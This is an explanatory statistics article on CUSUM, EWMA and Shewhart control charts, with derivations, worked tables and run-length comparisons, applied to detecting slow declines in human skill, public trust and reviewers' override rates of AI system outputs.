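# CUSUM and EWMA control charts as detectors of slow decline in skill, trust and human control

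## What control charts do and why fixed thresholds miss slow decline

A control chart is a graph of a repeated measurement, with limits on either side of the measurement's usual value. The people in charge of the process leave it alone while the readings stay between the limits, and look for a cause when a reading falls outside them. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the chart in 1924 for the manufacture of telephone parts, and it has since spread through industry and into health care. Two later designs, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart and the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, combine evidence from many readings, so they can detect small, lasting changes that Shewhart's chart tends to miss.

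Suppose a professional body tests a skill every month, and on average 80% of candidates pass. The pass rate is an *indicator*, a number that someone measures repeatedly. Luck and the mix of candidates make single readings vary around the mean with a standard deviation, called *sigma*, of 4 percentage points. The indicator's *baseline* is its mean and sigma while nothing has changed. Now suppose the underlying pass rate falls by half a sigma, from 80% to 78%, and stays there. If an alarm goes off only when a single month's result is more than three sigma from the baseline mean (below 68% or above 92%), it will take an average of 155 monthly readings, or almost thirteen years, to go off, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook.

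A *level threshold* is a fixed limit that triggers an alarm only when a single reading crosses it. A *Shewhart chart* also compares each reading by itself with limits, usually set three sigma from the baseline mean. Its advantage over a hand-picked threshold is that its limits are based on the indicator's own scatter.

### Average run length

Statisticians compare charts by their *average run length* (ARL), the mean number of readings until a signal. The ARL should be long while nothing has changed, since every signal is then a false alarm, and short after a real change. For a Shewhart chart with independent readings, each with the same probability p of falling outside the limits, the ARL is 1/p.

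If readings are normally distributed and nothing has changed, the chance p that a reading crosses either limit is 0.0027, so a false alarm comes about once in 370 readings. After the half-sigma fall, the lower limit is only 2.5 sigma below the new mean, while the upper limit is 3.5 sigma above it. This raises p to 0.0064, so an alarm comes about once in 155 readings, only 2.4 times as often as before the decline.

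These are averages, and individual waits vary widely. The chance of an alarm is about 7% over the twelve monthly readings in the first year after the fall, and it only just passes one half by the 108th reading. False alarms are as irregular, and a stable indicator has roughly a one in four chance of producing at least one in its first hundred readings. The figure of 370 also depends on the shape of the distribution. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) point out in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* that the guarantee that holds for every distribution is much weaker: at most about 11% of readings from a stable process will fall outside three-sigma limits.

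The delay arises because the chart does not use earlier readings. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* simulates seven readings from a process with mean 50 and sigma 5, then eight more after the mean has risen by about 1.3 sigma. No reading passes the limits at 35 and 65, and the highest of the fifteen, 60.7, comes before the shift. All eight later readings lie above 50, but a rule that tests each reading separately cannot detect that pattern.

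Pooling readings recovers that information. The average of 36 readings has a standard deviation one-sixth as large as that of a single reading, so a half-sigma fall in the indicator is a three-sigma fall in the average. Moving the limits inward works much less well. With limits at two sigma, a half-sigma fall triggers an alarm after about 14 readings on average, but a stable indicator triggers one every 22, so an alarm is weak evidence of a real change. Many factories add rules about runs, such as counting seven readings in a row on the same side of the mean as a signal. These rules shorten the delay, but according to the same chapter they also sharply reduce the time between false alarms.

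### Chance causes and findable causes

Control limits make sense only if some variation is not worth investigating. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) started from the observation that nobody can write the letter *a* twice in exactly the same way. Rough paper, uneven pencil lead and countless unknown influences make each letter different, but one person's letters vary within a recognisable range. Shewhart called the unknown influences chance causes. When they act as a constant system, an investigator can use past experience to predict the range in which future readings will fall, but not any single reading. Other causes, which he called assignable causes, come from outside that system, and an investigator can find and remove them.

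Two telephone products from the book show why it is hard to judge from a plain graph which peaks need investigation. Product A's monthly share of defective items averaged 1.1%, with peaks of 3.0% in May and 2.8% in October. Product B's averaged 0.95%, with peaks of 3.0% in February and 2.8% in November. The peaks look alike, but inspectors examined about 483 items of A a month and only 149 of B, and percentages from smaller samples vary more. Three-sigma limits calculated from these averages and sample sizes lie near 2.5% for A and 3.3% for B, so only A's two peaks called for an investigation.

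Whether a cause counts as assignable depends partly on money. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, defines an assignable cause as one that experiment can find without costing more than the discovery is worth. The same cause can therefore be assignable one year and not the next, if the cost of finding it or the value of the discovery changes. Shewhart's 1926 paper, *Quality Control Charts*, lists wear of machinery and the mental and physical condition of workers among the influences that may lie behind apparently uncontrollable variation, while the 1939 book treats tool wear as a clue that might, on further study, lead to an assignable cause.

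The choice of three sigma also rests on cost. Narrower limits catch more real problems but also send people looking for problems that don't exist. Shewhart chose three because experience in the factory had shown it to be acceptable, and he doubted that anyone could derive the best balance from probability theory. An indicator may need a different multiple if its false alarms and missed problems have different consequences. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a study of mosquito counts linked to dengue fever that allowed one false signal in ten years. With yearly data, that is an ARL of 10 readings, far below the textbook figure of 370.

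### Estimating the baseline, then monitoring against it

Charting has two main phases. In Phase I, the analyst gathers past readings, looks for odd stretches, removes any with a known, removable cause, and estimates the mean and sigma from the rest. In Phase II, the analyst plots each new reading as it arrives and compares it with the limits set in Phase I. Zwetsloot and colleagues add a preparatory phase for deciding what to measure and how, and a later one for checking whether the baseline still fits.

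The figures of 155 and 370 readings above hold only if the baseline is known exactly, which it never is. An average of 25 readings still has a standard deviation of a fifth of a sigma, a large error when the change to be found is half a sigma. Zwetsloot and colleagues say that a chart with an estimated baseline generally needs an impractically large Phase I sample to perform nearly as well as the theory promises. Shewhart was cautious for a different reason, which was that causes of trouble come and go, so a short calm stretch proves little. He thought that fewer than 25 successive samples of four would seldom justify calling a process stable. That is 100 readings, and a test that gives one reading a month would take more than eight years to supply them.

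The instability that Phase I is meant to exclude can also inflate its estimate of sigma. Shewhart had 204 measurements of the electrical resistance of an insulating material, which he averaged in groups of four, in the order they were taken. Several averages fell outside the limits, and further research found and removed the causes. The standard deviation of all 204 measurements was 465 megohms, while the scatter within the groups gave an estimate of 328. Using the larger figure as sigma would have made the limits about 40% too wide, because it included the effect of the instability.

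Shewhart later wrote the same 204 numbers on chips, mixed them in a bowl and drew them out one at a time. The chart of the shuffled numbers gave no signal. Shuffling had not changed their mean or spread, so the evidence of trouble had been in the order of the readings. An annual average, or a survey that merges several years of answers, can destroy such evidence.

### From Shewhart to CUSUM and EWMA

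The first control charts were developed for inspecting telephone parts. The telephone system used more than 110,000 kinds of parts, and some tests, such as timing how long a fuse takes to blow, destroyed the part. Inspectors had to judge production from samples, and the company wanted to cut scrap without paying for needless investigations. Shewhart reports an early trial on about thirty items made in very large numbers. Between 1923–24 and late 1926, as engineers traced and removed the causes of points outside the limits, the proportion of results under control rose from 68% to 84%, and the average share of defective items fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. The trial had no comparison group, so other improvements in manufacturing may have contributed.

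Control charts still detected slow change poorly. Shewhart knew that a chart could suggest a trend while every point stayed inside the limits. He advised engineers to take notice of such trends but thought it impossible to give a definite rule for them. Meanwhile, inspectors were developing partial rules. In *Methods of Deferred Sentencing in Testing the Fraction Defective of a Continuous Output*, Anscombe, Godwin and Plackett (1947) studied schemes that treat several defective items in quick succession as a sign that quality has deteriorated, even though one defective item would mean little.

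E. S. Page published the CUSUM chart in 1954. According to an EPFL summary, Page wanted a way to detect a change in a "quality number" such as the mean, and a criterion for deciding when to take corrective action. The chart adds up deviations from the baseline beyond a set allowance and signals when the total passes a limit. For a half-sigma shift, a common version signals after 38 readings on average, compared with 155 for the Shewhart chart. S. W. Roberts introduced the EWMA chart in 1959. It plots a weighted average in which older readings count for geometrically less. Zwetsloot and colleagues call the EWMA easier to understand but ad hoc, whereas the CUSUM has some provably optimal properties. They recommend running either one beside a Shewhart chart, which is better at detecting large shifts and isolated outliers.

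### Detecting a change and judging it

Researchers including Jan Kulveit and colleagues fear that humans will gradually lose influence as AI spreads, and have asked for metrics to track the loss. A metric needs a rule for deciding when it has changed. Without one, people can mistake ordinary noise for a decline, or explain away each small fall. It is an open question whether CUSUM and EWMA charts can supply that rule for human skill, trust and human control over AI. They were built for factories that could measure thousands of similar items under steady conditions. A national skills test or a survey of trust may produce one reading a year, and its method may change before there are enough readings for a baseline.

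Even a well-designed chart can't show whether a change is bad. Sigma measures how unusual a shift is, not how important it is. In a poll of 10,000 people, half of whom trust some institution, sampling alone gives a sigma of half a percentage point, so a half-sigma fall is a quarter of a point, which few people would care about. In a poll of 100, a half-sigma fall is 2.5 points. Zwetsloot and colleagues find that virtually every research paper on Phase II monitoring assumes that a change of any size should bring a signal as quickly as possible, and they criticise this assumption. Somebody who knows the process has to say which changes would matter, preferably before monitoring starts.

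Someone also has to judge why a measure has changed. The *override rate*, for example, is the share of an AI system's outputs or proposed actions that human reviewers reject or change. It may fall because the system has improved or because the reviewers have stopped reading carefully, and the chart could look the same in both cases. A fall in trust may likewise be a loss to society or a sensible response to an institution that has become less trustworthy. A signal is therefore a reason to investigate, as it was for the telephone engineers.

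Those engineers could often halt production while they searched. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that this is usually impossible in health care or social media monitoring, where the process continues after the alarm, and they want every chart to have a written plan for responding to a signal. An education ministry cannot suspend a profession because its test results have drifted down, but it could decide in advance that a signal will lead to a larger test, or to a trial in which people work for a time without AI assistance.

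## How CUSUM and EWMA charts add up small deviations

Both charts start from z, the number of sigmas by which a reading falls below the baseline mean. Because the concern here is decline, z is positive when a reading is worse than the mean. On the skills test (mean 80%, sigma 4 points), a month at 76% gives z = 1 and a month at 82% gives z = −0.5.

The obvious way to pool readings is to add up the z's. This makes a poor alarm, because the total wanders even when nothing has changed. After t readings its standard deviation is √t, which is 10 after 100 readings, and sooner or later it will cross any fixed limit. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, presents the CUSUM chart as this plain total with two repairs. The analyst subtracts an *allowance*, k, from each deviation before adding it, and puts the total back to zero whenever it would turn negative:

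Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from C₀ = 0

The chart signals when Cₜ exceeds the *decision limit*, h. Both repairs follow from comparing two explanations of the readings.

### Deriving the CUSUM from a likelihood ratio

Suppose the readings are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one sigma. One explanation is that the baseline still holds, so z has mean 0. The other is that the indicator has fallen by δ sigmas, so z has mean δ. The likelihood ratio of a reading is its probability density under the second explanation divided by its density under the first, and a ratio above 1 favours a decline. For two normal curves with the same spread, the constants cancel:

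f₁(z) / f₀(z) = exp(−(z − δ)²/2) / exp(−z²/2) = exp(δz − δ²/2)

The natural logarithm of this ratio is δ(z − δ/2). Densities of independent readings multiply, so the log ratios add, and the evidence for a decline over a run of readings is δ times the sum of (z − δ/2). The factor δ only changes the scale, so dropping it leaves the sum of (z − k), where k is half the target shift.

The right value for k is half the target fall δ, because the two normal curves cross midway between their means. If the target is a fall of one sigma, a reading half a sigma below the baseline is equally probable with or without the fall, so it adds nothing to the total. A worse reading raises the total and a better one lowers it. The total moves by −k per reading on average while nothing has changed, and by +k after a fall of δ. After a fall of only half the target, the total has no average movement and reaches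 h only by chance. In the common version of the chart, with k = 0.5, this happens when the shift is half a sigma.

The reset is needed because nobody knows when a change might start, and the sum above only compares "no change" with "a change before the first reading". A change could start at any reading, and each possible start has its own sum running up to the present. Cₜ is the largest of these sums, or zero if they are all negative. The formula doesn't have to recalculate every sum, because the starting point with the largest sum stays the same until that sum turns negative, after which a sum started at the next reading is larger.

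An example in Maghsoodloo's *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (2013) shows what happens without the reset. Maghsoodloo derives a chart from sequential testing, in which the analyst decides after each reading whether to accept the baseline, reject it or go on sampling. The chart plots a plain running total against a limit that rises at every reading by half the shift to be detected. The example uses 35 hourly readings, with a target mean of 12 and a rise to 13 as the shift to detect. The first thirty readings lie mostly below 12 and pull the total down to −8.1. The last five average 14.4 but raise the total only to 3.9, and by then the limit is 25.6. A CUSUM with resets, using the values of k and h that Maghsoodloo gives for the software version (0.37 and 3.70 sigmas), signals at reading 33.

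### Two directions, and yes-or-no outcomes

The formula above detects only a fall. To detect a rise as well, the analyst runs a second total with the sign of z reversed:

Uₜ = max(0, Uₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k), starting from U₀ = 0

The two-sided chart signals when either total exceeds h. The second total adds false alarms, so it is worth including only if somebody would act on a rise. That is likely for trust in an institution, which could move either way. The two totals can have different allowances if a small fall matters more than a small rise.

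Many indicators begin as yes-or-no outcomes: a candidate passes or fails, a reviewer accepts an AI system's output or rejects it. The same reasoning applies, with probabilities in place of normal densities. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, define the weights by two failure rates, the baseline rate c₀ and the smallest unacceptable rate c₁. Each outcome adds one of two amounts to the total, which again never goes below zero:

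- after a failure, log(c₁/c₀)
- after a success, log((1 − c₁)/(1 − c₀))

If 20% of candidates normally fail and a rate of 30% would be unacceptable, a failure adds 0.405 and a pass subtracts 0.134, so about three passes cancel one failure. The total holds steady on average when 24.8% of candidates fail. This rate, roughly midway between 20% and 30%, serves as the allowance. The analyst can update the chart after every candidate. If results arrive in monthly batches of 100, the analyst can get an equivalent chart by adding each month's number of failures minus 24.8.

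Detecting a fall in a rate takes different weights from detecting a rise, so *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* uses separate weights for each direction. If reviewers normally override 10% of an AI system's outputs and the chart is designed to detect a fall to 5%, each accepted output adds 0.054 and each override subtracts 0.693, so it takes about 13 acceptances to offset one override.

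These weights are the same for every case, although patients and exam candidates differ. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, describe a version for surgery in which a statistical model gives each patient an expected probability of death, p. The chart tests whether the odds of death have been multiplied by R, commonly 2. A death adds log(R/(1 − p + Rp)) and a survival adds log(1/(1 − p + Rp)), which is negative. With R = 2, a death adds 0.64 if the patient's risk was 5%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%. A survival subtracts 0.41 if the risk was 50%, about eight times as much as if it was 5%. A testing body could use candidates' earlier results to adjust for their differences in the same way. The chart would then depend on how well the model predicts, and an outdated model could produce a signal when skill had not changed.

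### The EWMA and its limits

A CUSUM gives full weight to every reading since its last zero and none to anything earlier. An EWMA lets old readings fade:

Eₜ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁, starting from E₀ = 0

Here λ (0 < λ ≤ 1) is the weight of the newest reading. Substituting the formula into itself shows that the reading before it has weight λ(1 − λ), the one before that λ(1 − λ)², and so on. With λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, and the latest ten readings make up 89% of the total weight.

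The teaching notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derive the variance from these weights. Each independent reading contributes its own variance times the square of its weight, and the squares form a geometric series. In units of sigma squared, the sum is:

Var(Eₜ) = [λ/(2 − λ)] × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ]

The second bracket soon approaches 1, which leaves a standard deviation of √(λ/(2 − λ)). For λ = 0.2 this is one-third of a sigma, so the EWMA varies as much as a simple average of nine readings. With λ = 0.05 it varies as much as an average of 39, and with λ = 0.4 as much as an average of four. At λ = 1 it uses only the latest reading and becomes a Shewhart chart.

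The limits lie L standard deviations of the EWMA on either side of the baseline, with L usually a little under 3. They start narrow and widen to a steady value, because an EWMA that begins exactly at the baseline can't move far in the first few readings. In the notes' example, with λ = 0.25 and L = 3, the limit is 0.75 sigma at the first reading, 1.10 at the fifth and 1.13 in the long run. Many charts use the steady value throughout, which makes them insensitive at first. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.86, the first reading would have to be 4.8 sigma from the baseline to cross the steady limit, but only 2.86 sigma to cross the exact limit for that reading. The first few readings might take only an hour in a factory, but they take years in an annual survey, where the exact limits are well worth the extra arithmetic.

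The best λ is smaller for smaller shifts. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated the best values for charts that give one false alarm every 500 readings on average. These are about 0.05 for a half-sigma shift, 0.12 to 0.15 for one sigma, and 0.36 or 0.37 for two. They noted that the values then common in the literature, 0.25 to 0.5, suit shifts of about two sigma. They also disagreed with the advice to pick whichever λ would have forecast past data best, because the chart is meant to guard against shifts that may not have happened yet.

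### Sixteen readings by hand

The table below shows sixteen invented monthly results from the skills test. The CUSUM has h = 4 and k = 0.5, which targets a fall of one sigma (4 percentage points). The EWMA has λ = 0.2 and exact limits at 2.86 standard deviations. The table also gives the total of the z's without allowance or reset.

| Month | Pass rate (%) | Fall, z | Plain total | CUSUM | EWMA | EWMA limit |
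|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.080 | 0.572 |
| 2 | 83.6 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.116 | 0.733 |
| 3 | 76.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.819 |
| 4 | 79.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.074 | 0.870 |
| 5 | 81.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.001 | 0.901 |
| 6 | 75.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.239 | 0.920 |
| 7 | 79.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.231 | 0.932 |
| 8 | 74.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.485 | 0.940 |
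| 9 | 77.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.508 | 0.945 |
| 10 | 75.6 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.626 | 0.948 |
| 11 | 74.4 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 0.781 | 0.950 |
| 12 | 78.8 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 0.685 | 0.951 |
| 13 | 73.6 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 0.868 | 0.952 |
| 14 | 76.4 | 0.9 | 8.9 | **4.3** | 0.874 | 0.952 |
| 15 | 74.8 | 1.3 | 10.2 | 5.1 | **0.959** | 0.953 |
| 16 | 76.8 | 0.8 | 11.0 | 5.4 | 0.928 | 0.953 |

In month 1 the CUSUM would be 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so it stays at zero. It rises to 0.3 in month 3 and returns to zero in month 4. From month 6 it rises with two small drops, and in month 14 it reaches 3.9 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 4.3, above its limit of 4. The EWMA crosses its limit a month later, at 0.2 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.874 = 0.959. It falls back within the limit in month 16, but the signal still calls for an investigation. The lowest monthly result is 73.6%, or 1.6 sigma below the baseline, so a Shewhart chart with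 its lower limit at 68% gives no signal. A second CUSUM for detecting improvement would never have risen above 0.4.

Without resets, the sum of z − k would have fallen to −2.4 by month 5 and risen to only 1.9 by month 14, so the resets account for more than half of the 4.3.

The CUSUM's one-month lead is specific to these numbers. Both charts signal at the same point on the sixteen readings in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, and the EWMA signals two readings before the CUSUM in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

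With a target shift of one sigma, a CUSUM of 4.3 is also a log-likelihood ratio of 4.3. The readings from month 6 to month 14 are therefore e^4.3, or about 74, times as probable if the mean fell by one sigma in month 6 as they are if the baseline still holds. This does not mean the odds of a decline are 74 to 1, because the chart uses the starting month that gives the most evidence of decline. It also repeats the test every month, so even an unchanged indicator will eventually produce such a ratio.

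A chart can signal even when the average has not moved. Bourazas calculates that if the standard deviation doubles while the mean stays the same, a one-sided CUSUM set to give a false alarm once in 200 readings will signal after about 15 readings on average. A sudden, large drop in the number of candidates taking a test could trigger an alarm in this way, unless the analyst recalculates the standard deviation for the smaller sample.

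### Estimating when the change began

The CUSUM can also be used to estimate when the change began, by taking the first reading after its last zero. In the table the last zero is in month 5, so the estimated start is month 6. The average fall since then is k plus the CUSUM divided by the number of readings since the zero, or 0.5 + 4.3/9 = 0.98 sigma. That puts the new pass rate at about 76.1%.

Real onsets are harder to date from the CUSUM's last zero. In the simulated series from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the mean rose after the seventh reading and the CUSUM signalled at the twelfth. A few high values before the change had kept the total just above zero since the first reading, so the estimate puts the start at reading 2, six readings too early. In an example by Bourazas, the change begins at reading 11 but the last zero points to reading 8. The estimate can also be too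 late, if a chance low reading soon after the change returns the total to zero.

So if a signal dates a decline to the month in which a profession adopted an AI tool, that is a reason to look at the tool, but the surrounding months deserve the same attention. The estimated size of the decline is always larger than k because of how it is calculated, so with k = 0.5 even a false alarm will come with an apparent fall of more than half a sigma.

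After a signal and a remedy, the analyst usually restarts the chart at zero. If there is a real chance the remedy failed, it makes sense to start partway up instead. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that starting at half of h shortens the average wait to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, when h is 5 and the shift is present from the start. The average time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

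### Why a plain cumulative plot is not a test

The plain total in the table shows the change more vividly than either chart. It stays near zero for five months and then climbs steadily to 11. JMP's *Interpret a Two Sided CUSUM Chart* explains that a shift in the mean appears on such a plot as a change in slope, which begins when the shift occurs. But the plot has no rule for deciding which changes in slope reflect real shifts. Totals of purely random readings also rise and fall for long stretches. After ten years of monthly data, such a total would have a standard deviation of about 11, so a value of 11 would be unremarkable.

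One remedy is the V-mask, a V laid on its side at the newest total with its arms reaching back over the earlier ones. The chart signals if any earlier total lies outside the arms. If the arms start h above and below the newest total and each moves outward by k for every reading further back, the mask gives the same signals as the two-sided CUSUM.

Surgeons often use a plot of this kind called the variable life-adjusted display, which adds up expected minus observed deaths. Steiner and Woodall object that it lets a surgeon build up credit. After a good spell, the line is far from the limit for poor performance, and a later deterioration must use up the credit before the line can cross that limit. The limits people draw on it also widen with time. In one of their simulated scenarios, patients had a 10% risk of death and six died in a row just before the hundredth patient. At the hundredth patient,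 every CUSUM was over its limit, compared with 32% of the displays. The display did better when mortality was too high from the first patient, so that no credit could build up, but only for about the first fifty patients.

The plot of observed minus expected events has the advantage that a value of 3 means three more events than the model predicted, whereas the values of a CUSUM of log-likelihood weights are not counts of events. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) combine the two in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. They draw the plain plot, run a CUSUM in the background, and colour the stretch of the plot from the CUSUM's last zero to its signal. The change in the plot over that stretch is the number of excess events. Steiner and Woodall likewise suggest showing surgeons the familiar display while a CUSUM generates the signals. The same arrangement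 would suit a public indicator, because a minister can understand "40 more failures than expected since March" without knowing what a likelihood ratio is.

### Choosing a chart and catching large jumps

The two charts detect shifts at about the same speed. Lucas and Saccucci matched an EWMA with λ = 0.133 to a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, so that both gave a false alarm about once in 465 readings. The EWMA took 10.1 readings to detect a one-sigma shift present from the start, and the CUSUM took 10.4. They advised choosing on practical grounds and staying with whichever chart an organisation already uses.

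The EWMA is easier to read than the CUSUM because it can stay in the indicator's own units and serves as a running estimate of the current level. In month 15 of the example, it is 76.16%, against a limit of 76.19%. The estimate lags behind a sudden change, and with λ = 0.2 it covers about two-thirds of the distance after five readings. Its smoothness can also mislead, because successive values share most of their data. Seven values in a row on one side of the baseline are therefore much weaker evidence of a shift than seven such readings on a Shewhart chart, and the usual rules about runs do not apply.

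The analyst chooses the size of shift each chart is tuned to detect, using k for the CUSUM and λ for the EWMA. A chart tuned to small shifts is slower to detect large ones. In Lucas and Saccucci's tables, an EWMA with λ = 0.05 detects a half-sigma shift in 29 readings on average, compared with 89 for λ = 0.5. For a three-sigma shift, the averages are 3.5 readings with λ = 0.05 and 1.9 with λ = 0.5.

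Another weakness of the EWMA is inertia. If a run of good luck has moved it towards the favourable limit when a decline begins, it must first return to the baseline. In the worst case, when it started at or near the opposite limit, Lucas and Saccucci's chart took 13.3 readings to detect a one-sigma shift instead of the usual 9.8, though they considered this situation highly unlikely. A CUSUM avoids the problem because a good run cannot take its total below zero. The difference could matter for skill or trust if results improved briefly just before a decline, for instance when a new tool lifts them at first.

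Neither chart is good at catching a sudden jump. Starting from zero, the CUSUM in the example signals at once only if a single reading is more than h + k = 4.5 sigma below the baseline. Once the EWMA's limits have settled, the reading must be 4.8 sigma below the baseline if the EWMA is at the baseline, and 8.6 sigma below if it is at the opposite limit. A drop of four sigma, from 80% to 64% on the skills test, would therefore not trigger an immediate signal on either chart, but a Shewhart chart would catch it the same month. Bourazas shows that a one-sided Shewhart chart is itself a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0, so by the half-the-shift rule it is the right chart for a shift of six sigma.

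A CUSUM is slower than a Shewhart chart to detect large shifts, so the advice is to run both and investigate a signal from either. With h = 5, a CUSUM takes an average of 2.0 readings to detect a four-sigma shift and a Shewhart chart takes 1.2. That difference hardly matters on a production line, but for a yearly indicator it is most of a year. Adding the Shewhart chart produces more false alarms, so Lucas and Saccucci recommend widening its limits to between 4.0 and 4.5 sigma when it accompanies an EWMA. At four sigma, a stable, normally distributed indicator would cross the limits about once in 16,000 readings.

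A combined scheme reacts to isolated errors as well as to real jumps. A coding mistake in one wave of a survey could look like a collapse of trust. For data prone to such errors, Lucas and Saccucci examined a rule that leaves out of the EWMA any single reading beyond about four sigma and signals only if the next reading is also extreme. They advised against using it routinely because frequent outliers are themselves a quality problem. With annual data, the rule would also delay the response to a genuine collapse by a year, so it is better to check the suspect reading straight away.

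Many recent designs feed the output of one chart into another, which is different from running two charts side by side. Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021) reviewed these designs in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* and found the added complication unjustified. An EWMA of an EWMA, for example, can give older readings more weight than the newest one. These designs tend to look good in comparisons where the shift is present from the first reading, but do worse when it comes later, as a decline in an established indicator usually would.

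## The tradeoff between false alarms and detection delay

Narrower limits make any control chart detect changes faster but also cause more false alarms. A fair comparison therefore uses charts with similar average run lengths (ARLs) when there is no change and looks for the shortest ARL after a change. The table below compares three charts this way. The Shewhart and CUSUM figures come from JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, and the EWMA figures come from *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (Knoth, Woodall and Tercero-Gómez, 2021). The Shewhart chart has three-sigma limits. The CUSUM is two-sided, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The EWMA has λ = 0.152 and exact limits at 2.915 standard deviations.

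| Shift (sigma) | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 500 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 35 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and detects a one-sigma shift about four times as fast. The Shewhart chart becomes the faster of the two once the shift reaches somewhere between 2.5 and 3 sigma. None of the three charts detects a quarter-sigma shift quickly. The CUSUM takes 139 readings, or more than eleven years of monthly data.

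The EWMA's lead over the CUSUM is partly an artefact, because all these figures are calculated for a shift that is present from the first reading, when the EWMA's exact limits are narrowest. That is also why the EWMA appears to beat the Shewhart chart at three sigma, although an EWMA that has been running for a while is slow to catch large jumps. The figures are also based on independent, normally distributed readings, a known baseline and a sudden shift. A decline that grows slowly takes longer to detect, and readings that resemble the ones just before them usually cause more false alarms.

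### Calculating a CUSUM's run length

A Shewhart chart's ARL is 1/p, but a CUSUM's total depends on earlier readings, so its ARL has no such simple formula. David Siegmund published a good approximation in 1985, which Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use because of its simplicity. For a one-sided chart, let D be the shift minus k, and let b be h + 1.166. Then:

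ARL = [exp(−2Db) + 2Db − 1] / (2D²), or b² when D = 0

D is the average change in the total per reading. The formula treats the total as moving continuously, but a real total moves in jumps and usually lands some way beyond h when the chart signals. The 1.166 corrects for this overshoot. A two-sided chart has two totals whose signal rates add, so its 1/ARL is the sum of 1/ARL for falls and 1/ARL for rises.

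For the CUSUM in the table, b = 6.166, and the formula gives:

- No shift: D = −0.5 on each side, so each total has an ARL of (476.3 − 6.166 − 1)/0.5 = 938. Together they signal once in 469 readings, against 465 in the table.
- Half a sigma: D = 0, so the ARL is 6.166² = 38.0, against 38.
- One sigma: D = 0.5, so the ARL is (0.002 + 6.166 − 1)/0.5 = 10.3, against 10.4.

In the last two cases the total on the other side signals too rarely to make a difference. The same calculation gives 140 readings for a shift of a quarter of a sigma and 3.9 for a shift of two sigma. It is less accurate for large shifts, giving 2.4 readings at three sigma instead of 2.6.

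The sign of D has the largest effect on how long the total takes to reach the limit. When D is positive, the total climbs steadily, and the delay is roughly the distance to the limit divided by the speed. When D is zero, the total has no trend, and the delay grows with the square of the distance. When D is negative, the total tends to fall, and the wait grows exponentially with the distance. A well-tuned CUSUM has a negative D before the change and a positive D after it, so raising h lengthens the time between false alarms much faster than it lengthens the delay. With k = 0.5 and h set to 4, 5 and 6, the formula gives one false alarm in 169, 469 and 1,286 readings, while the delay for a one-sigma shift rises only from 8.3 to 10.3 to 12.3 readings.

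### The best possible chart in the worst case

Whether another chart could do better than the CUSUM depends on how delay is measured, because a chart that detects early changes quickly may be slow to detect late ones. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, note that among procedures with the same ARL to false alarm, none has the shortest expected delay for every possible time of change.

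In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a chart by its worst case, the longest mean delay over every time at which the change might begin and every sequence of readings that might precede it. The best procedure has the shortest worst-case delay among all those whose mean time to a false alarm is at least some chosen number γ. Lorden proved that the CUSUM approaches this optimum as γ becomes large, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that it reaches the optimum exactly for every γ.

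The CUSUM's total starts at zero and never falls below it, so the expected detection delay is longest when the total is at zero as the change occurs. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) uses this to show that the CUSUM's worst case is a change at the first reading. Its ordinary ARL after a shift is therefore also its worst-case delay. An EWMA can be in a worse position than its starting point when a change occurs, because of its inertia.

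Moustakides's theorem requires independent readings and known distributions before and after the change. For a shift in a normal mean, the shift must be exactly 2k. Nobody knows in advance how large a decline in skill will be, so the theorem is better treated as a benchmark than as a guarantee.

Lorden's criterion is also pessimistic, and other criteria favour different charts. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, for example, has the shortest mean delay when the change comes long after monitoring begins, following many false alarms and restarts. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting times, whereas the CUSUM uses only the largest. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) compares the two for a half-sigma shift and one false alarm per 1,000 readings. The worst-case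 delay was 30.6 readings for the CUSUM and 34.1 for Shiryaev–Roberts. For a change in the distant future, the mean delay was 28.0 readings for the CUSUM and 27.4 for Shiryaev–Roberts, so an organisation would lose little by choosing the CUSUM under either criterion.

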